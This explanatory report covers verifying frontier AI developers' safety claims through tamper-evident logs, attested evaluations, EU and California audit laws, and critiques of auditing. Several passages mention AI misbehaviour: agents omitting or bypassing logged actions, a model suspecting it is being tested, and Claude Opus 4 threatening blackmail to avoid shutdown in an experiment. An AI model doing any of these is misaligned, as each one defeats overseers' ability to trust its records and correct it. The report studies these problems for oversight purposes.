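Every doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A log of eight entries needs three hashes because 8 is 2 × 2 × 2. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. An auditor would need more than a million hashes, or about 34 megabytes, to check the oldest entry in a plain hash chain of the same length.

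The developer can also use the tree to prove that the log has changed only by adding new entries. When the log contained only the first four entries, its head was 90. The developer can give the auditor the number 82, which stands for the four new entries, and the auditor can check that 90 and 82 combine to make 44. After the edit, the first four entries give 17, so the developer can no longer show that the new log extends the one whose head was 90.

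### Witnesses outside the company

All of this depends on someone outside the company having the earlier tree head. The developer signs each head with a private key. As transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains, the signature commits the log's operator to that head and makes any misbehaviour undeniable.

A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, each valid in itself, and show one to a regulator and the other to customers. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their auditing methods cannot stop this. transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* describes a remedy in which outside computers, called witnesses, follow the log and compare what they see. According to *tlog cosignature*, a witness's cosignature on a head means only that, at the stated time, this was the hash of the largest consistent version of the log that the witness had seen. An operator who wanted to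 show two versions would have to get signatures for both. A witness never has to see the entries themselves, so in principle even a rival company could act as one.

Public tamper-evident logs already protect billions of website certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026). For AI agents, the prototype that Bindschaedler and colleagues built adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per action. It groups the actions into batches of 100 and writes a hash of each batch to a public blockchain, at a price of $2.30 per 100,000 actions. In tests on artificial workloads, it detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry with no false alarms. The mathematics predicts that result, so the overhead and price are the more useful findings. Bindschaedler and colleagues say a blockchain is worth using only when the parties have not agreed on an outsider they all trust. For a company's internal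 audits, a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough. But if only the company runs the log, outsiders still have to trust the company, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out.

Developers can keep tamper-evident logs without making their secrets public. In the *Agent Flight Recorder* design, every action has its own encryption key, so an auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot read the rest. Developers can also delete personal data when they have to. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents of old rows but keeps their hashes, so the hash chain still passes its checks.

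These figures cover actions by agents that the company has already connected to a recorder. Extending such logs to everything a frontier developer does is much harder, and Brundage and colleagues reserve it for their highest assurance level.

### Linking a test result to a model

A log can perfectly preserve the statement that a particular model scored 3% on a test, even if staff tested a different model. Two methods can tie the result to the model more firmly.

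One option is to run the test inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that encrypts its memory and keeps out other programs, including the computer owner's. The hardware hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that only it has, producing a statement called an attestation. An outsider can use the attestation to check that the agreed test code ran. That code can also hash the model's weights and include the hash in the result. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes such a protocol. The auditor and the developer load the test code, the questions and the model into the secure environment, which runs the test, and they publish the attested result in a public register. Users can then check that the model they are talking to is the one that passed. A prototype ran typical safety benchmarks on Llama-3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. Google DeepMind's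 double-blind evaluation also ran in a sealed environment. In both cases, outsiders must trust the maker of the chip and assume that nobody has broken its protections.

The other way is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights, much like a hash, runs the test, and produces a proof that a model with exactly those weights gave those answers. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker. *NovaFabric* cites earlier work that used such proofs for the results of model evaluations. The drawback is that producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model, because the developer has to turn every arithmetic step into part of the proof, and large models need an enormous number of steps for each word they produce.

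Either kind of proof would verify only the computation in a single run. The developer might have run the test twenty times and published the best result. A tamper-evident log would help if the developer had to enter the weights' hash and the test settings before each run, because an auditor could then count the runs that started and ask about missing results. No proof about the computation would reveal whether the test was a poor one or whether the model recognised it as a test.

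### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act (European Commission text) will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system could become dangerous or has changed substantially, and monitor it once it is in use. The Act specifies what the logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 19 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws say otherwise.

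The European Union postponed these duties in July 2026. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and policing, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the relevant date will be covered only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2, 2030 whether or not their design changes.

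These duties leave out most of what an auditor of a frontier developer would want to know. They apply to high-risk systems in use, so they do not cover a developer's training runs, its unpublished tests or the meetings at which it approves a release. Neither article requires hash chains or outside witnesses, and the provider keeps its own logs. Zhao adds that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim. Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. As of September 2026, an international standard on AI logging was in final draft and a European one was awaiting approval.

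The July amendment also gives new powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. The office can order companies to keep any documents and data it needs to check their compliance, and its inspectors can copy and seal records during a visit. These powers cover most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Such an order can stop a company from deleting records, but it doesn't help if the company never recorded an event in the first place.

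### Unchanged but false or incomplete

All of these logging methods can prove that a record has not changed since someone made it, but not that it was true or complete then.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this by making an AI agent's software falsify its own log. An agent runs inside a program called a harness, which passes messages between the model and its tools and usually also writes the log. They added a hash chain to one harness and ran it 28 times. In 14 runs the harness left one of the model's replies out of the log, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its checks in all 28 runs.

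Logs can also have gaps when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool request at a time. When a model sent three at once, the harness rejected the message and recorded neither the message nor the rejection. Gaps like this appeared in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Misleading records were fairly rare (33 of the 365 that Dai and colleagues checked, nearly all from SWE-agent), but a reader who had only the log could not tell which records were misleading.

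Careful reading did not reliably detect altered logs. When Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 logs, one AI model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Another caught 85% but also flagged 42% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, caught 37%.

A separate log kept outside the harness worked much better. It recorded what passed between the harness and the model, and a program compared it with the harness's own log. With rules fixed in advance, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The model provider's own copy of the messages matched the outside log exactly. The researchers could be sure that all the traffic in their test environment passed through the recorder, which may be hard to arrange at a company. None of the 16 agent frameworks examined kept a log that an outsider could check without trusting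 the software that wrote it.

Zhao proves that better hashing cannot reveal an action that was never logged. Suppose a company states that a person approves every email its agent sends. The agent sends two approved emails and logs both. If it also sends a third, unapproved email without logging it, the log is identical, down to the last hash and signature. Anyone who reads only the log cannot tell the two cases apart, so the log alone can never show that the company's statement is true.

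Disproving the statement takes much less evidence. One email from the agent is enough if the company's mail server, run by a different team, recorded it and a complete list of approvals contains no match. Even then, the auditor needs to know who wrote each record. A click on "approve" logged by the agent's own chat window shows only that the window recorded a click, and the person may not have seen the recipient or the attachment. In another of Zhao's examples, the agent's log passes every check and contains three emails, but the mail server shows four from the same account. The agent may have bypassed its log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao would have the auditor report that the fourth email is undecidable and name the record that would have settled it.

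Developers' broader claims are also easier to disprove than to support. A single untested release would disprove a company's claim that it tests every model before release, but supporting the claim takes a full list of releases from someone other than the company. Customers could supply part of that list, and a cloud provider's bills could reveal large training runs. An independent record of a test that went badly inside the company is much harder to find. Certificate logs avoid this problem because browsers can refuse any certificate missing from them, which gives issuers a strong reason to log every one. Customers could similarly refuse to use a model version missing from a public log, but outsiders can't put the same pressure on a company to log an internal test they have never heard of.

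Tamper-evident logs make deception harder. A dishonest company can edit ordinary files after an auditor asks about them, but with a witnessed log it has to falsify or omit the entry when the event happens, before it knows what anyone will ask. It also has to hope that no record outside its control contradicts its account.

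## The case for independent bodies that set standards and license auditors

Even with an honest auditor and an accurate log, a safety claim can remain unsettled. In METR's review of the gpt-oss-120b tests, for example, only OpenAI knew what result would count as dangerous. A tamper-evident log has a similar weakness, because the developer usually chooses which events it records. Supporters of independent bodies therefore want someone other than the developer to set the standard and decide who may check compliance with it.

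They argue partly on democratic grounds that technical expertise alone cannot settle how much risk of catastrophe people should accept, so neither a company nor its auditor has any special right to decide. Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a group of members of parliament, argued in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that such decisions must rest with a government that answers to Parliament and takes advice from researchers.

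Readers can't tell a careful audit from a careless one by its result, since both can end in the same favourable opinion. An auditor who skips the difficult tests saves money and pleases the client, and people may not notice until there is an accident. An inspector who can read the auditor's files might notice sooner. If the inspector can also remove bad auditors from the market, good ones no longer have to compete with them on price.

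The inspector needs checking too, but it can have better incentives than an auditor. For example, it can be funded by a general levy instead of by the companies whose audits it reviews, so no company can punish it for a harsh finding by hiring someone else.

### Five kinds of independent body

Bodies that people call independent have very different powers.

| Kind of body | Example | What it can do | What it cannot do |
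|---|---|---|---|
| Public agency or testing institute | UK AI Security Institute | Test models that developers agree to share | Compel access or stop a release |
| Licensed private verifier | An IVO under California's SB 813 | Assess a model or developer by agreement | Enter a company uninvited or punish it |
| Overseer of auditors | Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (United States) | Register, inspect, fine and expel audit firms | Punish the companies whose accounts those firms audit |
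| Standards board | The joint AI committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC | Publish standards that laws and contracts can adopt | Make anyone follow them |
| Independent trust or committee inside a company | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Bind any other developer |

Public bodies have different legal powers. The British committee calls the AI Security Institute a global leader in testing, but points out that it is not a regulator. Developers can refuse to show it a model before release, and nobody has to act if the institute thinks a model is more dangerous than its developer does. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, has legal powers to obtain company records.

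A trust or committee inside a company can see confidential information without negotiating for access, and it can intervene before a release. Anthropic said in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the trustees would have no financial stake in the company and would eventually choose a majority of its board. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

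These powers depend on the company's own legal documents, which its owners can often change. Anthropic disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders could alter the Trust without the trustees' consent. Formal powers can also fail in practice. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The dispute was about his candour with the board, not a particular safety test, but a committee that tried to block a valuable release could face similar pressure. Such bodies may be more useful as an auditor's client, because an auditor that reports to independent trustees has less reason to please the executives whose work it examines.

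### How the American overseer inspects and punishes auditors

American audit firms used to review one another's work. After several accounting scandals, including the collapse of Enron, Congress replaced this arrangement with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, any firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with the board. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal financial regulator, appoints the board's five members, approves its budget and can overturn its penalties. Exactly two members must be current or former certified accountants, so accountants cannot form a majority. Most of the board's money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers.

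The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. Its inspectors select many audits because they look risky and some at random. They read the auditor's working papers and question the staff to find out whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion, but they do not repeat the audit. The published report describes the failings without naming the clients. The board publishes criticisms of the firm's quality control only if the firm fails to fix the problems within 12 months.

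PCAOB staff reported in 2025 that in 39% of the audits they inspected the previous year, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The figure had been 46% a year earlier. The 39% figure probably overstates the problem, since the inspectors look for risky audits, and the accounts themselves may still have been correct. But investors who read those opinions could not have known that the work behind them was inadequate.

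The PCAOB can fine audit firms, bar individuals and revoke a firm's registration, which stops the firm from auditing listed companies. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million, its largest penalty at the time, after hundreds of staff cheated on training exams and the firm misled investigators.

An overseer of AI auditors could work in much the same way. It would read the prompts, transcripts, scoring sheets and interview notes behind an auditor's opinion and check whether this evidence supported it. It would need inspectors who understood the tests, but fewer than if it had to audit every developer itself. Its sanctions would be harder to use, because only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model in depth, and expelling one might remove much of the available expertise.

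### Regulatory markets and a permanent standards board

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose giving private bodies more responsibility than auditors have. Their *Regulatory Markets* (2023) argues that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves do not answer to the public.

In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcome it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Every AI company must hire one of these regulators, which writes the detailed rules, develops ways to check compliance and monitors its clients. The government checks whether the clients are meeting the outcome and withdraws the regulator's licence if they are not. Private regulators compete to find rules that achieve the same outcome at a lower cost, whereas an ordinary auditor checks a company against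 somebody else's rules. A private regulator might also serve a company in several countries, if each government licensed it.

The design works best when the government can measure the outcome. For example, officials could set a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars and count the accidents. For rare disasters such as engineered pandemics, they can't wait for the outcome, so they would have to use indirect evidence like near misses or surprise tests. Judging that evidence takes much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

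In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue that publishing more auditing standards could do harm, because inconsistent standards would multiply and people would ignore them. They propose a permanent board that keeps revising both the standards and the methods of auditing, drawing on the experience of aviation, nuclear power and financial accounting.

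Claude Mythos 5.2 sometimes suspected that it was being tested, and such suspicion in models strengthens the case for constantly revising standards. If a standard prescribed one particular test and later models learned to recognise that test, the standard could lose much of its value even if every auditor applied it correctly. A permanent board could replace the test, provided it worked faster than standards committees usually do.

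### California's register of auditors and its voluntary verifiers

California has gone furthest towards putting these ideas into law. The first version of its Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) resembled a regulatory market. The state's attorney general would have designated private bodies for three years at a time to certify AI models (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

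A later version replaced this with a public commission that would write both minimum and advanced safety standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the verifiers in that version "super-auditors", able to judge whether a system exceeded the minimum. Legislators then dropped the commission and its standards too.

On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of the bill, along with Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that industry could not be expected to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

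According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from January 1, 2029 without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, so the registration requirement does not seem to apply to an outside test of a model's abilities that is unrelated to a legal duty.

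Registered auditors have to follow these rules:

- They may not audit a company if they have a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A reasonable fee for the audit does not count as such an interest.
- They may not audit systems or controls that they designed or ran for the client.
- They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the matter under audit.
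- Their reports must state what they did not assess and any material gaps in their evidence or access.
- They must keep their reports and the supporting documents for at least ten years.
- They may not stop their own employees from reporting violations to the authorities, or retaliate against those who do.

An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore give a client a favourable report and start negotiating for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

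Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may then investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Before removing an auditor, it must explain why and give the auditor a chance to correct or contest the problem.

AB 1405 treats licensed accountants differently from other auditors. If they follow their profession's standards, they count as meeting the law's independence rules, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. Professional certification has advantages, since a licensed accountant has passed exams, gained supervised experience and can lose the licence for misconduct. ISACA, an association for people who audit computer systems, launched a credential in AI auditing in 2025. But a certificate of this kind is a better sign that someone knows how to gather and document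 evidence than that they could find a hidden ability in a frontier model. AB 1405 does require other registered auditors to put together teams with the necessary expertise, and accountants' professional code requires competence.

SB 813 adds the voluntary tier. An auditor can apply to become an independent verification organisation (IVO) by showing the agency that it can assess AI risks and choose suitable measurements. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows an IVO to charge the company it assesses a market rate, but not a fee that depends on the result. The agency has to write procedures for suspending IVOs over problems such as conflicts of interest, false statements, poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and on funding changes that affect its independence.

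The final version gives developers much weaker legal protection than the first did. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A developer could present a passed audit as evidence, and the court would decide how much weight to give it. Failing to comply with a standard does not by itself create liability.

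Nine days after signing both laws, Newsom brought their deadlines forward with *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The agency must now publish the criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, instead of January 1, 2028, and open the register by December 1, 2027, instead of January 1, 2029. The order does not change when unregistered audits become illegal.

California's system lacks the routine inspections that the PCAOB carries out. The agency can examine an IVO's application and investigate complaints about registered auditors, but neither law requires it to review a sample of audits each year. A careless audit that satisfies both the auditor and the client may never produce a complaint. California also doesn't yet have its own safety standard for auditors to apply, although SB 813 requires working groups to help identify suitable ones.

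Newsom's order also asked for advice on stronger rules, and the state published the resulting recommendations in November. Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised on them. The state would set baseline standards and require independent checks throughout training, development and use, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains. This mix of public goals and private methods is close to a regulatory market. However, CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* notes that the experts also want legislators to consider having the state assign the auditors, so that developers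 could not choose their own.

None of this is law, and Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature does not return until December 7. Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 requires a legislative commission on technology to study the licensing of IVOs and recommend a bill, which could place them under an existing agency or a new one. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027, according to its article *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised on some of the bills in other states.

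### Different rules in different places

The Business Software Alliance (2026), which represents software companies including Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed SB 813 in a letter to the bill's author. It argued that AI crosses borders, so auditors should follow international standards instead of Californian ones. It also objected to creating a class of official verifiers before deciding which uses of AI need an audit and what the audit should examine.

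Fragmented state rules are a reasonable worry. Ya Libnan's *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, counts more than 600 AI bills in 47 states. If each state licensed auditors by its own criteria, a developer might pay for several audits covering nearly the same questions. Auditors would spend scarce time on paperwork, and small ones might quit.

SB 813 partly addresses this objection by requiring the agency, as far as practicable, to align its criteria with existing professional standards and accept audits done under substantially similar rules. The alliance considers this too weak because the agency still makes the final decision. Waiting for international agreement also has a drawback. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that leading developers have agreed with the White House to hire outside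 auditors by December 31. They will therefore choose their auditors months before California has to publish its first criteria.

Governments could also agree on common goals and leave enforcement to national bodies. Robert Trager, who works on AI governance at Oxford, proposes an international standards organisation modelled on those for aviation, shipping and finance. *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, a Bulgarian summary of his argument in *Foreign Affairs*, explains that the organisation would certify countries that wrote its standards into law, but would not send inspectors into companies. It would also encourage certified countries to trade AI technology only with one another. The Financial Action Task Force already works this way against money laundering. Around 200 jurisdictions apply its standards, partly because banks avoid countries on its blacklist.

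The alliance's complaint about competence is harder to answer. SB 813 requires the agency to consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, but it does not require minimum experience, recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. A state designation could therefore make a weak auditor look trustworthy. The size of that risk will depend largely on the criteria the agency publishes in May. The alliance also fears that the liability rule will push companies into buying audits as a legal defence, though people who want more auditing may welcome that.

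### Verifiers that compete to be lenient

If developers can choose their verifier, verifiers have a reason to be lenient. Evidence from vehicle emissions testing supports this concern. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied about 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*. Garages with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. A frontier developer is a much larger customer than a motorist, so losing it would hurt a verifier far more.

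California's ban on result-dependent fees removes only the most direct incentive to favour the client. A verifier paid the same whatever it reports can still expect to lose the client next year if the report is unfavourable. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to keep on good terms with the developers, as CalMatters reported. If the state assigned the auditors, a developer could no longer replace a strict one.

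Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) propose another remedy in *Both Eyes Open*, which uses game theory to model a regulatory market. In the model, paying private regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch works badly, because companies become more careful when regulators watch more closely. Regulators then have fewer unsafe companies to catch and lose their reason to invest in better methods. Bova and colleagues recommend always paying regulators unless the government discovers that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have found. This rewards regulators for staying alert even when every company behaves well. But the government would still need its own inspectors or surprise tests to discover what regulators miss.

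### Capture by the companies under supervision

Even if developers could not choose their auditors, they might influence the oversight body. Regulators rely on the industry for information and often recruit from it, and they can come to share its view of what is reasonable. The AI industry is especially well placed to influence its regulators because it employs so many of the relevant experts. SB 813 requires the agency's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies, alongside safety experts.

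OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the two California bills, and the Axios article describes the state as largely aligned with the developers it regulates. This is weak evidence of capture, since a company may support a good law. Developers can also influence assessors without paying them. OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 in free model access to investigate a cyberattack by OpenAI's own agents, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR needed the computing power, and the gift does not show that its findings were biased. Still, an overseer should know about such help and decide whether to allow it.

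The PCAOB's legal protections and separate funding did not stop KPMG from obtaining confidential information through staff it hired from the board. Some KPMG partners got lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, then had the paperwork for some of those audits reviewed and altered before the inspectors arrived. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle federal charges over this and over cheating on training exams.

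A body that oversees AI auditors could reduce this risk by choosing which audits to inspect at short notice, telling few people which ones it has chosen, and making inspectors wait before they join a firm they have examined. It would also have to pay inspectors well enough to keep them, because AI companies are competing for the same people.

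## The case against relying on audits

When an audit fails, supporters of audits usually propose a better auditor, or an overseer for the auditors. Sceptics doubt that another layer of checking would help, for different reasons. Some think audits comfort people without making them safer. Some fear that audits will replace stronger measures, such as government inspection. Others argue that nobody can yet test a frontier model well enough to certify it. Still others, including people close to President Trump, oppose compulsory audits because they want developers to police themselves.

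### Comfort in place of safety

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made the best-known version of the first argument long before there were AI auditors. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1999), he argued that Britain and North America had started to audit hospitals, teaching and the environment, as well as company accounts, in response to political demands for accountability. An auditor cannot watch everything that happens in a hospital, so the auditor examines its internal controls, and the hospital learns to produce documents that suit the audit. The hospital can then pass the audit even if its patients do badly. Power argued that people expect more from audits than audits can deliver, and that audits can harm the organisations they examine.

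The accord that leading AI developers signed at the White House in September 2026 fits this description closely. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the text, which says outside auditors will assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could truthfully answer yes about a monitoring system that would miss the most dangerous behaviour. The National Law Review points out that the accord does not set testing methods or require anyone to publish the audit reports. Yet Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, immediately said that the commitments should make people more confident in the labs' technology.

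Critics call this kind of false comfort "audit washing", by analogy with greenwashing. Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu made the charge in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). They warned that a poor audit is at best meaningless and at worst distracts from harm or even excuses it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI accountability held back by ‘audit-washing’ practices*. But they favour well-designed audits, as does Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's AB 1405. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), she warns that companies may test models as a performance to reassure the public, and says that strong legal requirements can prevent this.

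*Fairness Audits as Theater* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) examines bias in algorithms such as COMPAS, which predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. It argues that an algorithm can pass every fairness test and still perpetuate racism, because the tests measure the algorithm and not the world in which people use it. Auditing whole companies, as Brundage and colleagues propose, would reduce the equivalent problem for frontier models, but no audit of a developer can cover everything its customers do.

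Some scholars, including Maltby (2007) in *There is no such thing as audit society*, have also disputed Power's thesis. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, answers some of his critics with a model of the audit trail as a "formative process", in which keeping a record also shapes the organisation that keeps it. If he is right, tamper-evident logs may have the same problem, because staff who know which decisions are logged may discuss the awkward ones elsewhere.

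### What people think an audit guarantees

Accountants use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what auditors promise. A financial auditor promises "reasonable assurance" that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement. Many people take this to mean the company is honest and financially healthy.

In 1993 Brenda Porter, an accounting researcher, divided the gap between what people expect of auditors and what auditors do into three parts. People expect some things that no auditor could reasonably deliver, standards demand too little, and some auditors do less than the standards demand. Based on a survey in New Zealand, she attributed about half of the gap to weak standards, a third to unreasonable expectations and the rest to poor work.

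Better rules and auditors could close most of a gap like that one, but people would still expect too much of even a perfect audit. For example, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage from its 2025 models was very low, but listed significant reservations. Someone who heard only the conclusion might think outsiders had certified the models as safe. Apollo Research evaluates models itself, yet its *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* lists false confidence among the possible drawbacks of audits, along with overfitting, where developers get better at passing audits without getting any safer.

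Brundage and colleagues want every report to state an assurance level and the assumptions behind its findings. The findings would lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer held. This would help an insurer or a regulator who reads the report, but probably not a customer who sees only the headline.

### Audits in place of inspection, liability or limits

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of large technology companies, argued in *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023) that audits could entrench the industry's power and distract governments from more effective structural reforms. It did not dismiss all audits. It said that investigations by journalists and academics, who did not need a contract with the company they investigated, had galvanised campaigns against harmful AI.

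In September 2026, Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, similarly called for "a structure that doesn't rely on this industry's permission to do its job" (AI Now Institute, *Related Press*). Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center went further after the White House meeting, saying that the only way to reduce the risks is through legal liability, regulation and an end to the race that drives developers to make unsafe decisions (NEPM, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

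The law can give government inspectors the right to enter a company's premises, demand records and stop work without the company's permission, and the company cannot replace a strict inspector with a lenient one. The United States already stations inspectors permanently at its nuclear power plants, and the Food and Drug Administration inspects drug factories. Private evaluators of AI have much weaker powers. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio got four, although the voluntary standard it follows says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

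Advocates of auditing doubt that governments could staff such inspections, and they can also point out that stronger measures need evidence. A court has to know what a developer did before holding it liable, and a limit on development does little if nobody can tell whether companies are obeying it. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the industry in September to slow down, he proposed using embedded evaluators to verify the slowdown, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026).

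Whether audits displace these measures therefore depends on what a company gets for being audited. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) notes that California dropped the strong legal protection it had planned for certified developers, although an audit can still help a company limit its liability. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* describes the White House accord as an attempt to sidestep new government rules, but the accord also suggests that turning its commitments into law may later make sense. Legislators can avoid this displacement by refusing to accept an audit as a substitute for other duties.

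### How delegated checking failed at Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Supporters of outside audits and supporters of government inspection can both cite the crashes to support their position.

Airlines could not fly the MAX until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had certified its design. The FAA made the final decision but could authorise Boeing employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. About 1,500 people at Boeing worked in this system, supervised by an FAA office with about 45 staff. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. A separate FAA group decided how much training pilots would need.

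The system failed to catch the danger in MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's command. Boeing had designed it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 the company extended it to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser on the tail about four times as far. The new version relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the airflow. Boeing did not submit certification documents describing the change. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key engineers and the group responsible for pilot training did not. In both crashes, false readings from the sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

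In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to this kind of fault and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but a committee of the House of Representatives found that they had not told the agency. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

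In its 2020 final report, the committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of openness, along with "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". A panel of international aviation regulators had already concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. In a third inquiry, experts appointed by the Transportation Secretary found the delegation system effective and recommended keeping it. Congress kept it, but required the FAA to approve each employee who does the delegated work and prohibited managers from interfering with those employees.

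Boeing's checkers were its own employees, so the case is stronger evidence against self-certification than against outside auditors. But it also shows that a regulator can lose its understanding of a product when others do the detailed work. Any checker, inside or outside the company, also has to find out when the product changes, and AI developers change their products far more often than aircraft makers do.

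Government inspection has also missed a serious defect. In late 2019 the FAA took over issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX from Boeing. In January 2024 a panel blew off one of these aircraft in flight because Boeing's workers had not replaced four bolts. The FAA had not noticed, and Boeing could find no record of the work.

### Tests too immature to certify a model

Some of the harshest criticism of AI testing comes from the people who do it. In July 2025 researchers at the UK AI Security Institute examined tests for "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* summarises their complaints that many of the tests relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses or control conditions, and that researchers often exaggerated the results. The institute compared this work to 1970s studies that mistakenly concluded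 that chimpanzees had learned sign language.

In an Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and kept closing off the model's other options until they got it. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, defends the approach as a way to show people what the risks look like. The experiment shows what a model can do under particular conditions, but an auditor would also want to know how often those conditions occur.

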